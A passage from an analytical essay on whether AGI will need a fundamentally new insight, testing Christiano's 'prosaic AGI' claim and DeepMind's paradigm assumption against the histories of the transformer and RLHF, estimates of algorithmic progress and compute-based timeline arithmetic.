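| Current paradigm continuation (Shah and colleagues) | Any algorithm for learning or search that exploits large-scale compute and data, plus tools and scaffolds | Progress stalls indefinitely before AI becomes dangerous, or developers switch to a method outside the paradigm |

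It is hard to think of a method that would fall outside DeepMind's definition. A successor to the transformer would count as an algorithmic innovation, and so would a learning rule copied from the brain to replace gradient descent. A system that evolved computer programs by trial and error would count as search with a lot of computation. Even Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, seems to fit fairly well because it relied on massive search, though hardly anyone would call it an example of how companies build AI in 2026.

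Shah and colleagues give two examples of what their definition excludes. One is a system that makes minimal use of learning, like the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. The other is mind uploading, which would copy a human brain into a computer. Hardly any critic of current AI expects either to produce the first AGI. Critics mostly want a different way of learning, which the definition already allows.

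A harder case would be a program that learned as much as a child does from as little experience, on one ordinary computer. It would contradict the first of the three ideas, because scale would no longer be important, but fit the third, because it would use computation and data extremely efficiently. The definition doesn't settle whether such a program would be the end of the paradigm or its success.

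Whether progress hits a wall is a better test of DeepMind's assumption. If training runs grow 10,000-fold over GPT-4's by 2030 and the resulting systems stop getting more capable, the assumption will be in serious doubt, however the paradigm is defined. No such stall has begun since April 2025, and agents have continued to complete longer tasks. The broad definition would still offer some protection if a stall were temporary. Suppose progress stopped for three years and then resumed because somebody invented a new learning algorithm. The stall would not have been indefinite, and the algorithm would count as an innovation within the paradigm. DeepMind's assumption would therefore have been right, even though a critic who had said that AGI needed a new learning algorithm would also have been right.

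So the assumption can fail, but mostly because progress halts permanently and hardly ever because of a new insight. That is reasonable for a planning assumption, and Shah and colleagues say they chose it partly because they couldn't plan without some model of how developers will build AI. But it makes the assumption a poor guide to whether AGI needs a new insight.

The four versions also aren't neatly nested. A copied brain might need no new idea about how intelligence works, because its makers could reproduce the wiring without understanding it. It could therefore fit Christiano's wording but fall outside DeepMind's paradigm.

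### Arguing for one version and relying on another

People may defend a broad version of the claim because it is easier to defend, then reason from a narrow version because it has more useful consequences. DeepMind's paper does this, probably unintentionally. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk of *goal drift*, in which a model's goals change because of what it learns while people are using it, partly because models aren't good enough at this kind of learning. Current architectures sacrifice some ability to reason through long sequences of steps so that developers can train them in parallel, and Shah and colleagues suggest that sufficiently powerful reasoning may not arise "without significant architectural innovation".

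But their definition of the current paradigm allows new architectures. If a company introduced one next year that reasoned and learned much better during use, the paradigm would have continued as they assumed, but this reason for postponing work on goal drift would be gone. They assume only that learning and search will remain dominant, while their reason for postponing the work requires architectures to stay roughly as they are. That requirement is much closer to the frozen-methods claim, and none of the six claims supports it.

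They do recommend watching how well models learn during use, so they would have some warning. Their second reason was that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test that skill, were easy for people and hard for AI. That reason has weakened since 2025, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

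## Tests for what counts as a new insight

Christiano's version of the claim fails if the builders of the first AGI need a fundamentally new idea, but he never explained how to recognise one. His essay and later arguments over the same question suggest five tests, mostly in passing. The transformer and RLHF are good test cases because the key papers on them appeared in June 2017, about seven months after his essay, and both became central to how companies build AI.

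### Foreseeability

The simplest rule is that an idea counts as new if it wasn't on researchers' list of candidates at a stated date. Christiano's phrase "unknown unknowns" comes closest to this. A forecaster needs an actual list to apply the rule, but researchers rarely write one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote something similar in a table of dated forecasts that he published on 1 January 2018 and reprints in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He had no candidate in mind. But he was sure that somebody was already working on it and thought papers about it had most likely appeared, according to his later comment quoted in *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024).

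It has been hard to say whether he was right. Four years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) wrote that people were excited about transformers, foundation models (large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses) and unsupervised learning, but that these all seemed to him to be derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he would be terribly disappointed and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. After ChatGPT became famous, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) credited language models with fulfilling the forecast in 2023. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, agreed and named the transformer paper as the key one, but admitted he hadn't known that the advance would be language models.

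Transformers could do more in 2026 than in 2022, and more people cared about them, but they were still a kind of deep learning. Brooks was right that the field would soon have a new centre of attention, though it is doubtful that anything *beyond* deep learning arrived.

His forecast also shows the main weakness of the foreseeability test, which is that the result depends on what the list includes. The transformer paper had been out for about six months when he published his table, yet he couldn't pick out the idea. Almost no idea will count as new if the list includes everything in print, but a great many will if it includes only what leading researchers expected to matter.

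### Runnable code

Christiano used a more concrete standard for what researchers already knew when he judged that work on capability was ahead of work on alignment in 2016. By that standard, AGI needs no new insight if someone at the stated date could have written a program and said it might work with enough compute and tuning.

A program has to be more specific than a list. Anyone can write "better memory" on a list, but a programmer has to decide what the system stores, when it looks things up and what happens when two memories conflict.

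Almost no idea counts as a new insight if "enough compute" has no limit. In the 1960s a programmer could have written a loop that generates every possible computer program in order of length, runs each one for a while and keeps whichever does best on a long set of tests. If any program can be intelligent, that loop would eventually find one, though the universe doesn't contain enough computing power to run it for long enough. Taken literally, then, the rule implies that AI has needed no new insight since the 1960s. The rule gives a sensible answer only if it limits compute, for example to what a company could buy within 20 years. Whether an idea counts then depends on how much compute it saves.

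"Might work" needs a minimum probability too. A person who writes a program and gives it a 1% chance of working satisfies Christiano's wording as well as one who gives it a 60% chance.

To find out whether people needed an idea, we have to ask whether an engineer who hadn't thought of it could have written some other program with a fair chance of achieving the same results. For example, an engineer in November 2016 could have coded a transformer in a few hundred lines of ordinary matrix arithmetic if she had thought of it, but this shows only that the idea was simple to implement.

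### Consequences for alignment

Christiano defined prosaic AGI to decide what safety researchers should work on. This suggests counting an idea as new if it changes what they have to solve to make the system safe. A new architecture or optimisation method would not normally count, since he thought alignment proposals hardly depended on either.

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), co-written by Christiano, listed five research problems. Two came from giving a system the wrong objective, which might lead it to cause harmful side effects or to score well in a way its designers never intended. A third came from objectives that are impractical to evaluate often, which leaves people unable to supervise everything the system does. The other two were dangerous experiments during learning and bad behaviour in conditions unlike those in training. A researcher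 can check whether any later technique solves one of these five problems or creates a sixth.

Whether an advance counts as a new insight may have little to do with how original the technique is. Predicting the next word is an old idea, but training a model to do it on a large share of human writing gives the model a good deal of information about what people mean by their requests, even before any training with rewards. Developers can then ask for something in English where they once would have had to write a formula, which changes the alignment problem considerably. A highly original optimisation method might make training a hundred times cheaper but leave all five problems unchanged.

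The result of this test also depends on disputed views about alignment. A researcher who believes that well-chosen rewards will shape what a model cares about will probably think that RLHF changed the problem a great deal. A researcher who believes that a model can earn the same rewards for quite different reasons will see the old problem with a different way of calculating the reward.

### Explanation

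If we take Christiano's phrase "the nature of intelligence" at face value, an idea counts as new when it teaches us something fundamental about how intelligence works. This test suits people who want to understand minds, but it can mislead people who want to predict what engineers will build. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines in 1824. A forecaster in 1700 who expected the theory to come before the engine would have been wrong.

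Trained networks complicate the tests further, because people may learn more about intelligence from the result of training than from the method. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as a huge experiment in John Locke's theory that the mind begins as a blank slate and learns from experience. He judged that the experiment had failed so far, because GPT-2's knowledge was superficial and it had no cognitive model of the world.

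Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, written before GPT-4 came out. He suggested that human brains also start by predicting patterns and add layers of abstraction until some of the layers work like logic. In that case, a large enough predictor would learn a model of the world as one of its deeper patterns, and nobody would have to design it as a separate part. He noted that when one area of the brain dies, another can usually take over its work, which suggests that the areas differ largely because of what they have learned. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and nobody supposes that a five-year-old lacks a part of the brain that adults have. One child is a very small sample, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on the theory.

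If the theory is right, language models have revealed a fundamental idea about intelligence without involving a new one. Their training objective is old. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* traces it to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s.

The test has no agreed measure of how much an idea explains, and researchers may not be able to explain AGI until long after they build it. If they built it in 2030 but didn't understand it until 2050, they wouldn't know before then whether it contained an insight.

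### Ancestry

Alexander proposed a different way to judge the size of an insight in May 2026. In Astral Codex Ten, he arranged the landmark discoveries behind language models as an evolutionary tree, running from neural networks (1950s) through multilayer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to RLHF (2022) and chain of thought (2024). Any two chatbots of 2026 have a recent common ancestor, while a chatbot and another descendant of the 1967 networks may have only a very distant one. By his measure, the older the last method that current systems and AGI share, the bigger the insight that AGI needs.

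Alexander thinks that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun, who doubts language models more than deep learning, would put the last common ancestor at about 2010. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and such a hybrid is hard to place on a tree because it has more than one parent. RLHF is also hard to place, because it came from outside language-model research. Christiano and his colleagues first used it with deep networks on video games and simulated robots. Alexander's dates mark when each method became important to chatbots, which is not quite the same as which methods descended from which.

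Descent also doesn't limit how much the descendant can differ. Alexander's earlier forecasts make this clear. He gave a 90% chance that the first system most people accept as AGI will descend, in some important way, from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3. He put the chance at 66% that it will do so without a further paradigm shift centred on *neurosymbolic* systems, in which people deliberately add symbols and rules to a neural network, as Marcus recommends. The chance that it will do so with no further paradigm shift of any sort was 40%. Each statement includes the one before, so subtraction gives the full picture:

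| Outcome | Alexander's probability |
|---|---|
| AGI does not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning | 10% |
| It does, with a neurosymbolic paradigm shift | 24% |
| It does, with some other paradigm shift | 26% |
| It does, with no further paradigm shift | 40% |

He therefore thought AGI would very likely belong to the same family, and gave even odds that it would both belong to the family and need a new paradigm. According to *Open Thread 228*, Marcus gave only a 10% chance of full AGI without any paradigm shift.

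The 40% figure rests on a looser test than it seems to. Alexander took no further shift to mean that AGI would not differ from the AI of the time much more than that AI differed from the AI of 2015. The transformer and RLHF both arrived in between, so by this measure another change as large as the transformer might not count as a paradigm shift. Yet in May 2026 he used the transformer as his standard example of one.

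### The transformer and RLHF

The transformer and RLHF both built on earlier work. In 2016 the usual network for translation was *recurrent*, meaning it read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Researchers had been adding attention to such networks since about 2014, and the transformer kept the attention but removed the recurrence. Before RLHF, researchers had already trained systems on people's comparisons in smaller problems, and one remedy that Amodei and colleagues discussed in 2016 was training a model to predict the reward. The 2017 team made the approach work with deep networks and a practical amount of human effort.

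The table grades both ideas from the standpoint of November 2016.

| Test | Transformer | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Partly new. Christiano had listed attention as an ingredient, but as an addition to a network and not as the main part of one. | Mostly old. Researchers had described the problem and the general form of this solution. |
| Runnable code | Mostly old. Engineers could already write a large recurrent network with attention and hope that it would scale, though it would have been slower to train. | Old as a way to teach a task from human judgments. As a way to make AI do what people really want, nobody can write the program even now. |
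| Alignment | Old. Christiano counted architecture among the details that alignment proposals hardly depended on. | Partly new. Developers no longer need a formula for the reward, but they have to worry about answers that only seem right. |
| Explanation | Mostly old. The design makes distant connections easier to learn, without any theory of thought behind it. What large transformers turned out to learn may be more informative. | Old. It depends on the fact that a network can learn to predict which answers people prefer. |
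| Ancestry | A medium step. On Alexander's tree the last shared method is deep learning, seven years earlier. On a finer tree it is attention, about three years earlier. | A small step. A chatbot and the base model underneath it share everything up to the end of pretraining. |

Neither idea is clearly and fundamentally new by any of the tests, although they are two of the most important changes to AI in the past decade. Critics often say, perhaps rightly, that AGI needs another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. If the table is roughly correct, an AGI that needed one could still be prosaic in Christiano's sense.

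The tests differ most on which of the two ideas matters more. The transformer was probably the bigger step for capability growth, and it is the longer branch on Alexander's tree. But RLHF mattered more for alignment, because a safety researcher who foresaw the transformer in 2016 would have had little reason to change her plans, while one who foresaw RLHF could have started work on its weaknesses.

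The choice of test should depend on what the answer is for. Runnable code, with a stated limit on compute, matters most for forecasting when AGI will arrive, because it bears on whether developers can get there by spending money and effort. Ancestry also helps, since the age of the last shared method gives a rough idea of how long a replacement might take to appear. Somebody choosing a safety project should use the alignment test and needn't worry much about whether the next architecture is original. The explanation test is for psychologists, philosophers and anyone else who wants to know what intelligence is. People shouldn't apply a verdict reached for one purpose to another. For example, AGI needn't be far away just because language models haven't explained the mind.

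### Hindsight

Once we know which idea worked, we can easily find its pieces in older papers. A Freethink article does this for the whole field. It names four breakthroughs (deep networks, transformers, RLHF and reasoning models) and argues that the mechanisms behind all of them existed by the 1990s or earlier. For instance, the kind of reinforcement learning developers now use goes back to policy-gradient methods from 1992. On this account, the new element each time was a source of data: a large collection of labelled pictures, then the web, then human ratings, then programs that check whether an answer is right.

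The article's best evidence is that researchers spent about a year adjusting a different architecture, the state-space model, in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. This is a good reason to think that the transformer was replaceable. But the researchers knew what score they had to reach and that a network could reach it. In 2016 nobody knew either, and a team might well have given up after the first fifty adjustments.

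Finding all the parts in old papers also leaves out the work of choosing them. Suppose researchers in 2016 had 50 established techniques, and the winning system needed the right three. There are

$$\binom{50}{3} = \frac{50 \times 49 \times 48}{6} = 19{,}600$$

ways to choose. Picking out one of them takes $\log_2 19{,}600 \approx 14$ bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. Christiano expected the builders of prosaic AGI to learn "a few more bits" about which approach works, and he didn't count that as a new insight. Choosing between three equally likely architectures takes only about 1.6 bits, so his view is reasonable there. It is less obviously reasonable at 14, even though every one of the 50 techniques is old.

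The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a similar effect in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). After a scientific revolution, he argued, the winners write textbooks in which earlier work leads naturally to the current view, and students can no longer see that there was a revolution. A list of the four breakthroughs in AI, each with its ancestors from the 1990s, can mislead in the same way. It can also get dates wrong. Freethink tentatively credits RLHF to a 2022 OpenAI paper, although Christiano and his colleagues had published it five years earlier.

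### How finely to describe an idea

How old an idea is depends on how it is described. The transformer can accurately be described as a neural network trained by gradient descent, an idea that is decades old. It is also a deep network with attention, which was about two years old as an idea in November 2016, and a network that connects the parts of a text through attention with no recurrence, which had not yet caught on at that time. Similarly, RLHF is old if described as learning from rewards, but recent if described as a way to make a chatbot follow instructions.

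Brooks has described the same technology at three levels without contradicting himself. In 2022 he called transformers a front end to deep learning. In 2026 he counted language models as the next big thing, and in the same post he wrote that the recent successes rest on linear threshold systems, an early form of the units in today's networks, which researchers had developed by 1960. At that level, neural networks have had no new idea for more than 60 years.

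When machines were still some way from writing long creative works, passing standard exams or even passing the Turing test, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggested that the necessary algorithms and hardware might already exist and lack only the right training data. Transformers later did well at all three tasks. Whether the prediction was right depends on whether a transformer counts as a new algorithm or as a better arrangement of an old one.

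Kuhn wrote in a 1969 postscript that a scientific revolution might seem revolutionary only to a single community of perhaps fewer than 25 people. Machine translation researchers could reasonably regard the transformer as a revolution in 2017, while a roboticist could see it as one more kind of deep learning. They would disagree about the level of description and possibly nothing else, so the claim that AGI "needs a new insight" means little unless the person making it specifies the level.

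### Many small steps

Suppose developers reach AGI after changing their methods ten times over the next decade, and any competent engineer would call each change a tweak. The final system might still have little in common with the first. If we judge each change separately, AGI needed no new insight, but comparing the first and last systems may suggest that it needed a large one.

Foreseeability is especially vulnerable to this. Imagine a forecaster in 2016 who has an 80% chance of listing each of the ten changes correctly, and suppose for simplicity that the chances are independent. Her chance of getting the whole route right is

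$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

So every step could be fairly predictable, and the finished system could still surprise nearly everyone. Christiano doesn't specify in his definition whether to judge each step separately or all of them together.

A large jump in ability isn't good evidence of a large new idea either. Alexander compares AI with human evolution. He thinks the roughly five million years separating people from chimpanzees' ancestors were enough time to make the brain bigger but not to invent a fundamentally new architecture for it. If he is right, a fairly small change in design and a larger brain took our ancestors from simple tools to cities.

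Kuhn's distinction between normal science and paradigm change can be applied to many advances taken together. In normal science, researchers agree on which puzzles are worth solving and what a good solution looks like. In a paradigm change, those standards change too. By this measure, the transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need," was normal science, because it trained a network to translate and scored the translations against human ones, as other papers did. By 2026, developers were training one model for nearly everything and measuring how long a task it could finish by itself. The puzzles and the standards had both changed in between, and it is hard to attribute the change to a single paper. But a field can change its standards without learning anything fundamental about intelligence, so even a clear paradigm change in Kuhn's sense wouldn't prove that AGI needs a new insight in Christiano's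 sense.

### What a dated list can settle

Most of these difficulties would be smaller if people wrote down their answers before they knew the result, especially for the foreseeability and runnable-code tests. For foreseeability, a useful list would have a date, a limited number of entries, and descriptions precise enough to exclude some ideas. Brooks's forecast had dates but no rule for what lay "beyond" deep learning, so the same transformers could look like a failed prediction in 2022 and a successful one in 2026. If he had written that leading systems would stop using gradient descent by 2027, there would be little to argue about. For runnable code, the entry is the program itself, with a limit on compute and a probability that it will work. A program that nobody can yet afford to run would remain untested, but the list would prevent anyone from falsely claiming later that they had already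 written it.

A list of problems can settle about half of the question for alignment. Researchers can write down the problems they expect to face, as Amodei and colleagues did, and later check whether a new technique has added to them. They will still have to judge whether the technique has solved any of them, and people can disagree about that for a long time, as they have about RLHF.

The ancestry test needs a different kind of list. People can agree in advance on the tree, including which methods get their own branch and how to treat hybrids, but they can't identify the last common ancestor of current systems and AGI until somebody builds AGI. Until then, they can only give probabilities, and some will be easier to score than others. It should be possible to tell whether engineers deliberately built symbolic rules into a system, although an agent that calls a calculator is already a borderline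 case. It will be much harder to tell whether the system differs "more" from its predecessors than they differed from the AI of 2015.

For the explanation test, a researcher can list in advance the questions that a theory of intelligence ought to answer, such as how people learn so much from so few examples, and later check whether anyone has answered them. But she can't list the missing explanation itself without already having it, so no list can settle the test in advance.

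## Measuring insights in units of compute

Under the runnable-code test, whether an idea counts as new depends on how much compute it saves. Researchers who study AI progress already measure such savings, so they could in principle replace the word "fundamental" with a number. A tweak might cut the compute needed for a result by 5%, and a great insight might cut it a thousandfold. This number is useful for forecasting but is a poor measure of how deep an idea is.

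### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

To compare two ways of training a model, pick a level of performance $P$, such as a particular loss or benchmark score. If the old method needs $C_{\text{old}}(P)$ units of training compute to reach it and the new method needs $C_{\text{new}}(P)$, the *compute-equivalent gain* is

$$G(P) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P)}{C_{\text{new}}(P)}.$$

*Effective compute* is the physical compute $C$ of a training run multiplied by this gain:

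$$C_{\text{eff}} = G \times C.$$

It is the amount that the old method would have needed for the same result.

Suppose a new technique reaches a certain loss with $C = 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the old method needs $10C$.

1. The gain is $10C / C = 10$.
2. The new run has an effective compute of $10 \times 10^{24} = 10^{25}$ FLOP, though the developer paid for only a tenth of that.
3. If the old method follows the scaling law $L = aC^{-k}$ with $k = 0.1$, the new technique multiplies the loss at any given budget by $10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$, a cut of 21%.
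4. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a developer who kept the old method would need $\log 10 / \log 4 \approx 1.7$ years of growth to catch up.

Step 3 assumes that the gain is 10 at every budget, which is often false. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. They call an improvement *scale-invariant* if its gain stays constant as budgets grow, and *scale-dependent* if it changes.

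### How fast effective compute has grown

The early measurements covered image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published models in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) does something similar for text, but by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of past systems instead of rebuilding them. Its starting point is a scaling law in which the loss depends on the number of weights $N$ and the amount of data $D$. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, both quantities then grow in effective terms with the calendar year $Y$:

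$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no model can get below, and the growth rates $g_N$ and $g_D$ measure algorithmic progress. The fit gives the halving time of about eight months that DeepMind relied on, and a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. But the model assumes everyone's methods are equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that companies with more compute tend to have better methods, and that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about an order of magnitude.

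Another weakness is that most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, which can be used to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate of the rate of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases it on a best-fit line through the 2023–2025 models that used the least training compute for their level of ability. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached. This is easier than reaching a new level, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. Epoch AI's *The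 least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't by itself produce new ones.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× (95% interval 1.5× to 64×) |
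| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× (2× to 50×), or 10× to 20× by other methods |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | All training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

The intervals are so wide that the central figures deserve little trust, and a careless calculation can produce almost any figure. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold gain every month for a year would give $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree much better, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but they don't measure the same thing, since one comes from training compute, one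 is a guess by Amodei and one comes from the prices of open models.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) also measured the gain from reasoning training, by estimating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The researchers fitted a curve from pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's actual compute. The gain was about 9× on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, it ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×, even though reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

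By comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, the researchers attributed roughly half of that gain to reasoning training and half to thinking for longer. Since gains multiply, an even split of 10× is about 3.2× from each. Users pay for the longer thinking every time, and the long chains used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The gain also varied by subject. With its largest thinking budget, Claude's gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics contest as on GPQA, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

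### A few large steps or many small ones

If AI advances through thousands of small improvements, AGI may not depend on any single missing insight. In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI probably advances this way, as other fields do. He cited a large literature on innovation which finds that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, though he allowed exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

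Hanson was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed, though two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test based on citations, which follow nearly the same distribution in most fields once they are scaled by the field's average. If AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. The test is weak because if a paper's citations depend on its rank within its field, they will look the same however large the top advance was. Hanson partly conceded this in a later note.

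Gundlach and colleagues tested lumpiness more directly by training small networks with and without particular innovations. Most changes to the transformer improved efficiency by less than 2×. Reverting four improvements made since 2017 together reduced efficiency by only 1.33×, although their separate gains multiplied to 3.55×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T did because the other parts don't suit the engine, so an engineer who tested only that swap would overestimate how much better engines contributed to a century of progress.

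The transformer itself was different. They trained it alongside an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, at a range of sizes. Above a floor of 1.9, the LSTM's loss fell as $C^{-0.067}$ and the transformer's as $C^{-0.093}$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

$$G \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39},$$

where $C$ is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The measured gain was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one, and extrapolation gives about 77× at the budgets of 2017.

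The other large scale-dependent change was a correction to a rule about budgets. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger network, with the number of weights growing as $C^{0.73}$. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in a paper usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, found that weights and data should grow at the same rate. The mistake cost little in small runs and more in large ones. At 2023 budgets, the full reconstruction is

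$$\underbrace{352}_{\text{LSTM to transformer}} \times \underbrace{3.7}_{\text{Chinchilla}} \times \underbrace{2.6}_{\text{everything else}} \approx 3{,}400.$$

Gundlach and colleagues give the total as 3,360×. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for gains that multiply.

That is very lumpy, but the evidence is thin. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the authors extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, though the two changes would still make up most of it. The authors also couldn't test innovations that companies kept secret. But even if a long tail of small improvements filled the entire gap between their total and the older estimate of 22,000×, the two large changes would still make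 up $\log 1{,}309 / \log 22{,}000 \approx 72\%$ of the older estimate on a log scale.

So Hanson's general rule doesn't seem to fit pretraining. His practical conclusion holds up better, because he was arguing against the idea that a single team would suddenly jump far ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. At threefold a year, 77× equals about four years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the transformer's gain at only 7.2× (with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×), or nearly two years. The transformer's inventors published the design, and much of its advantage appeared only as everyone's budgets grew, so one large idea can produce years of smooth progress.

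Improvements in data look much more like the world Hanson described. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that combined public training recipes from several years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same period. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better recipes gave 3.7×. The data gains came from broader web scraping and better filters, none of which resembles the transformer. However, the models were small, and small models may benefit most from careful data selection because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text.

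If progress came mainly from small tweaks, AI systems that can propose and test tweaks should speed it up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration by August in public records of algorithm optimisation, including contests to train a small language model or image classifier quickly. Language models had contributed to some of the records in these contests. METR found the result puzzling because a team had reported in January that a simple model advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems it tried.

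Another objection, from a commenter on Hanson's post, is that AI abilities might arrive suddenly even if every advance is small. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and each by itself added nothing to the explosion, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

### Forecasts that count insights

The Median Group, a small research group, built an interactive model that forecasts AGI from the rate at which researchers find insights. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes its main assumption, that progress relies on accumulating "fundamental advances in our understanding" that improve capacity without using more resources. Because the model assumes that AGI needs new insights, it can't be used to test whether it does.

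Any forecast of this kind needs a list of past insights, a rate of discovery and an estimate of how many AGI will require. In the simplest version, if researchers have found $n$ insights at a rate of $r$ a year and AGI needs $N$ in total, the remaining time is

$$t = \frac{N - n}{r}.$$

Suppose researchers have found 60 of the necessary insights in 60 years and continue at the same rate. If 60 is 80% of the total, AGI is 15 years away, and if it is half, AGI is 60 years away. Researchers can use history to argue about the number found ($n$) and the rate of discovery ($r$), but history doesn't show the total needed ($N$), and the forecast depends mostly on $N$.

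Gundlach's results make two more of these assumptions doubtful. Counting insights treats them as roughly equal, but the transformer produced a gain hundreds of times larger than a better activation function did. The Median Group also wanted to separate advances in understanding from the effects of more compute, but the two can't be separated when an idea's value depends on how much compute developers use with it.

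### The frozen-algorithm claim as a sum

Forecasters can turn the frozen-methods claim into a date by starting with an assumed requirement and counting how quickly effective compute approaches it. If the methods of the starting year need $R$ FLOP, the largest run is $C_0$, physical compute grows by a factor $h$ a year and algorithms improve by a factor $a$, then

$$t = \frac{\log (R / C_0)}{\log h + \log a}.$$

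Take PaLM's $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 2022 as the start, and assume purely for illustration that the methods of 2022 would need $10^{34}$, a value in the middle of the range that Cotra considered for 2020 methods. Developers then have to cover a factor of 4 billion. If physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the distance divides up like this:

| Algorithms improve each year by | Years needed | Covered by physical compute | Covered by algorithms |
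|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (frozen) | 15.9 | 4,000,000,000× | 1× |
| 1.09× (Gundlach's small improvements) | 15.0 | 1,100,000,000× | 3.7× |
| 1.57× (public recipes and data, 2019–2025) | 12.0 | 18,000,000× | 230× |
| 3× (older estimate for pretraining) | 8.9 | 230,000× | 18,000× |
| 10× (Epoch AI's guess) | 6.0 | 4,100× | 990,000× |

The first two rows are probably unrealistic as forecasts, since they require developers to keep quadrupling their largest runs into the late 2030s. But they show how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's underestimate of this rate may have made her original median date of around 2050 more than a decade too late. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* does a more elaborate version of this calculation. It starts from a rate of 2.5× a year in computer vision and adjusts for how well that rate carries over to transformative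 AI.

In the first row, "no new insight" means that nobody changes the methods. Christiano's claim allows any row, provided that none of the algorithmic progress comes from a fundamentally new idea. The fourth row needs a gain of about 18,000×, which could come from about fourteen separate doublings or from a single discovery. Christiano might count the doublings as engineering and the discovery as a new insight, but they count equally in the calculation.

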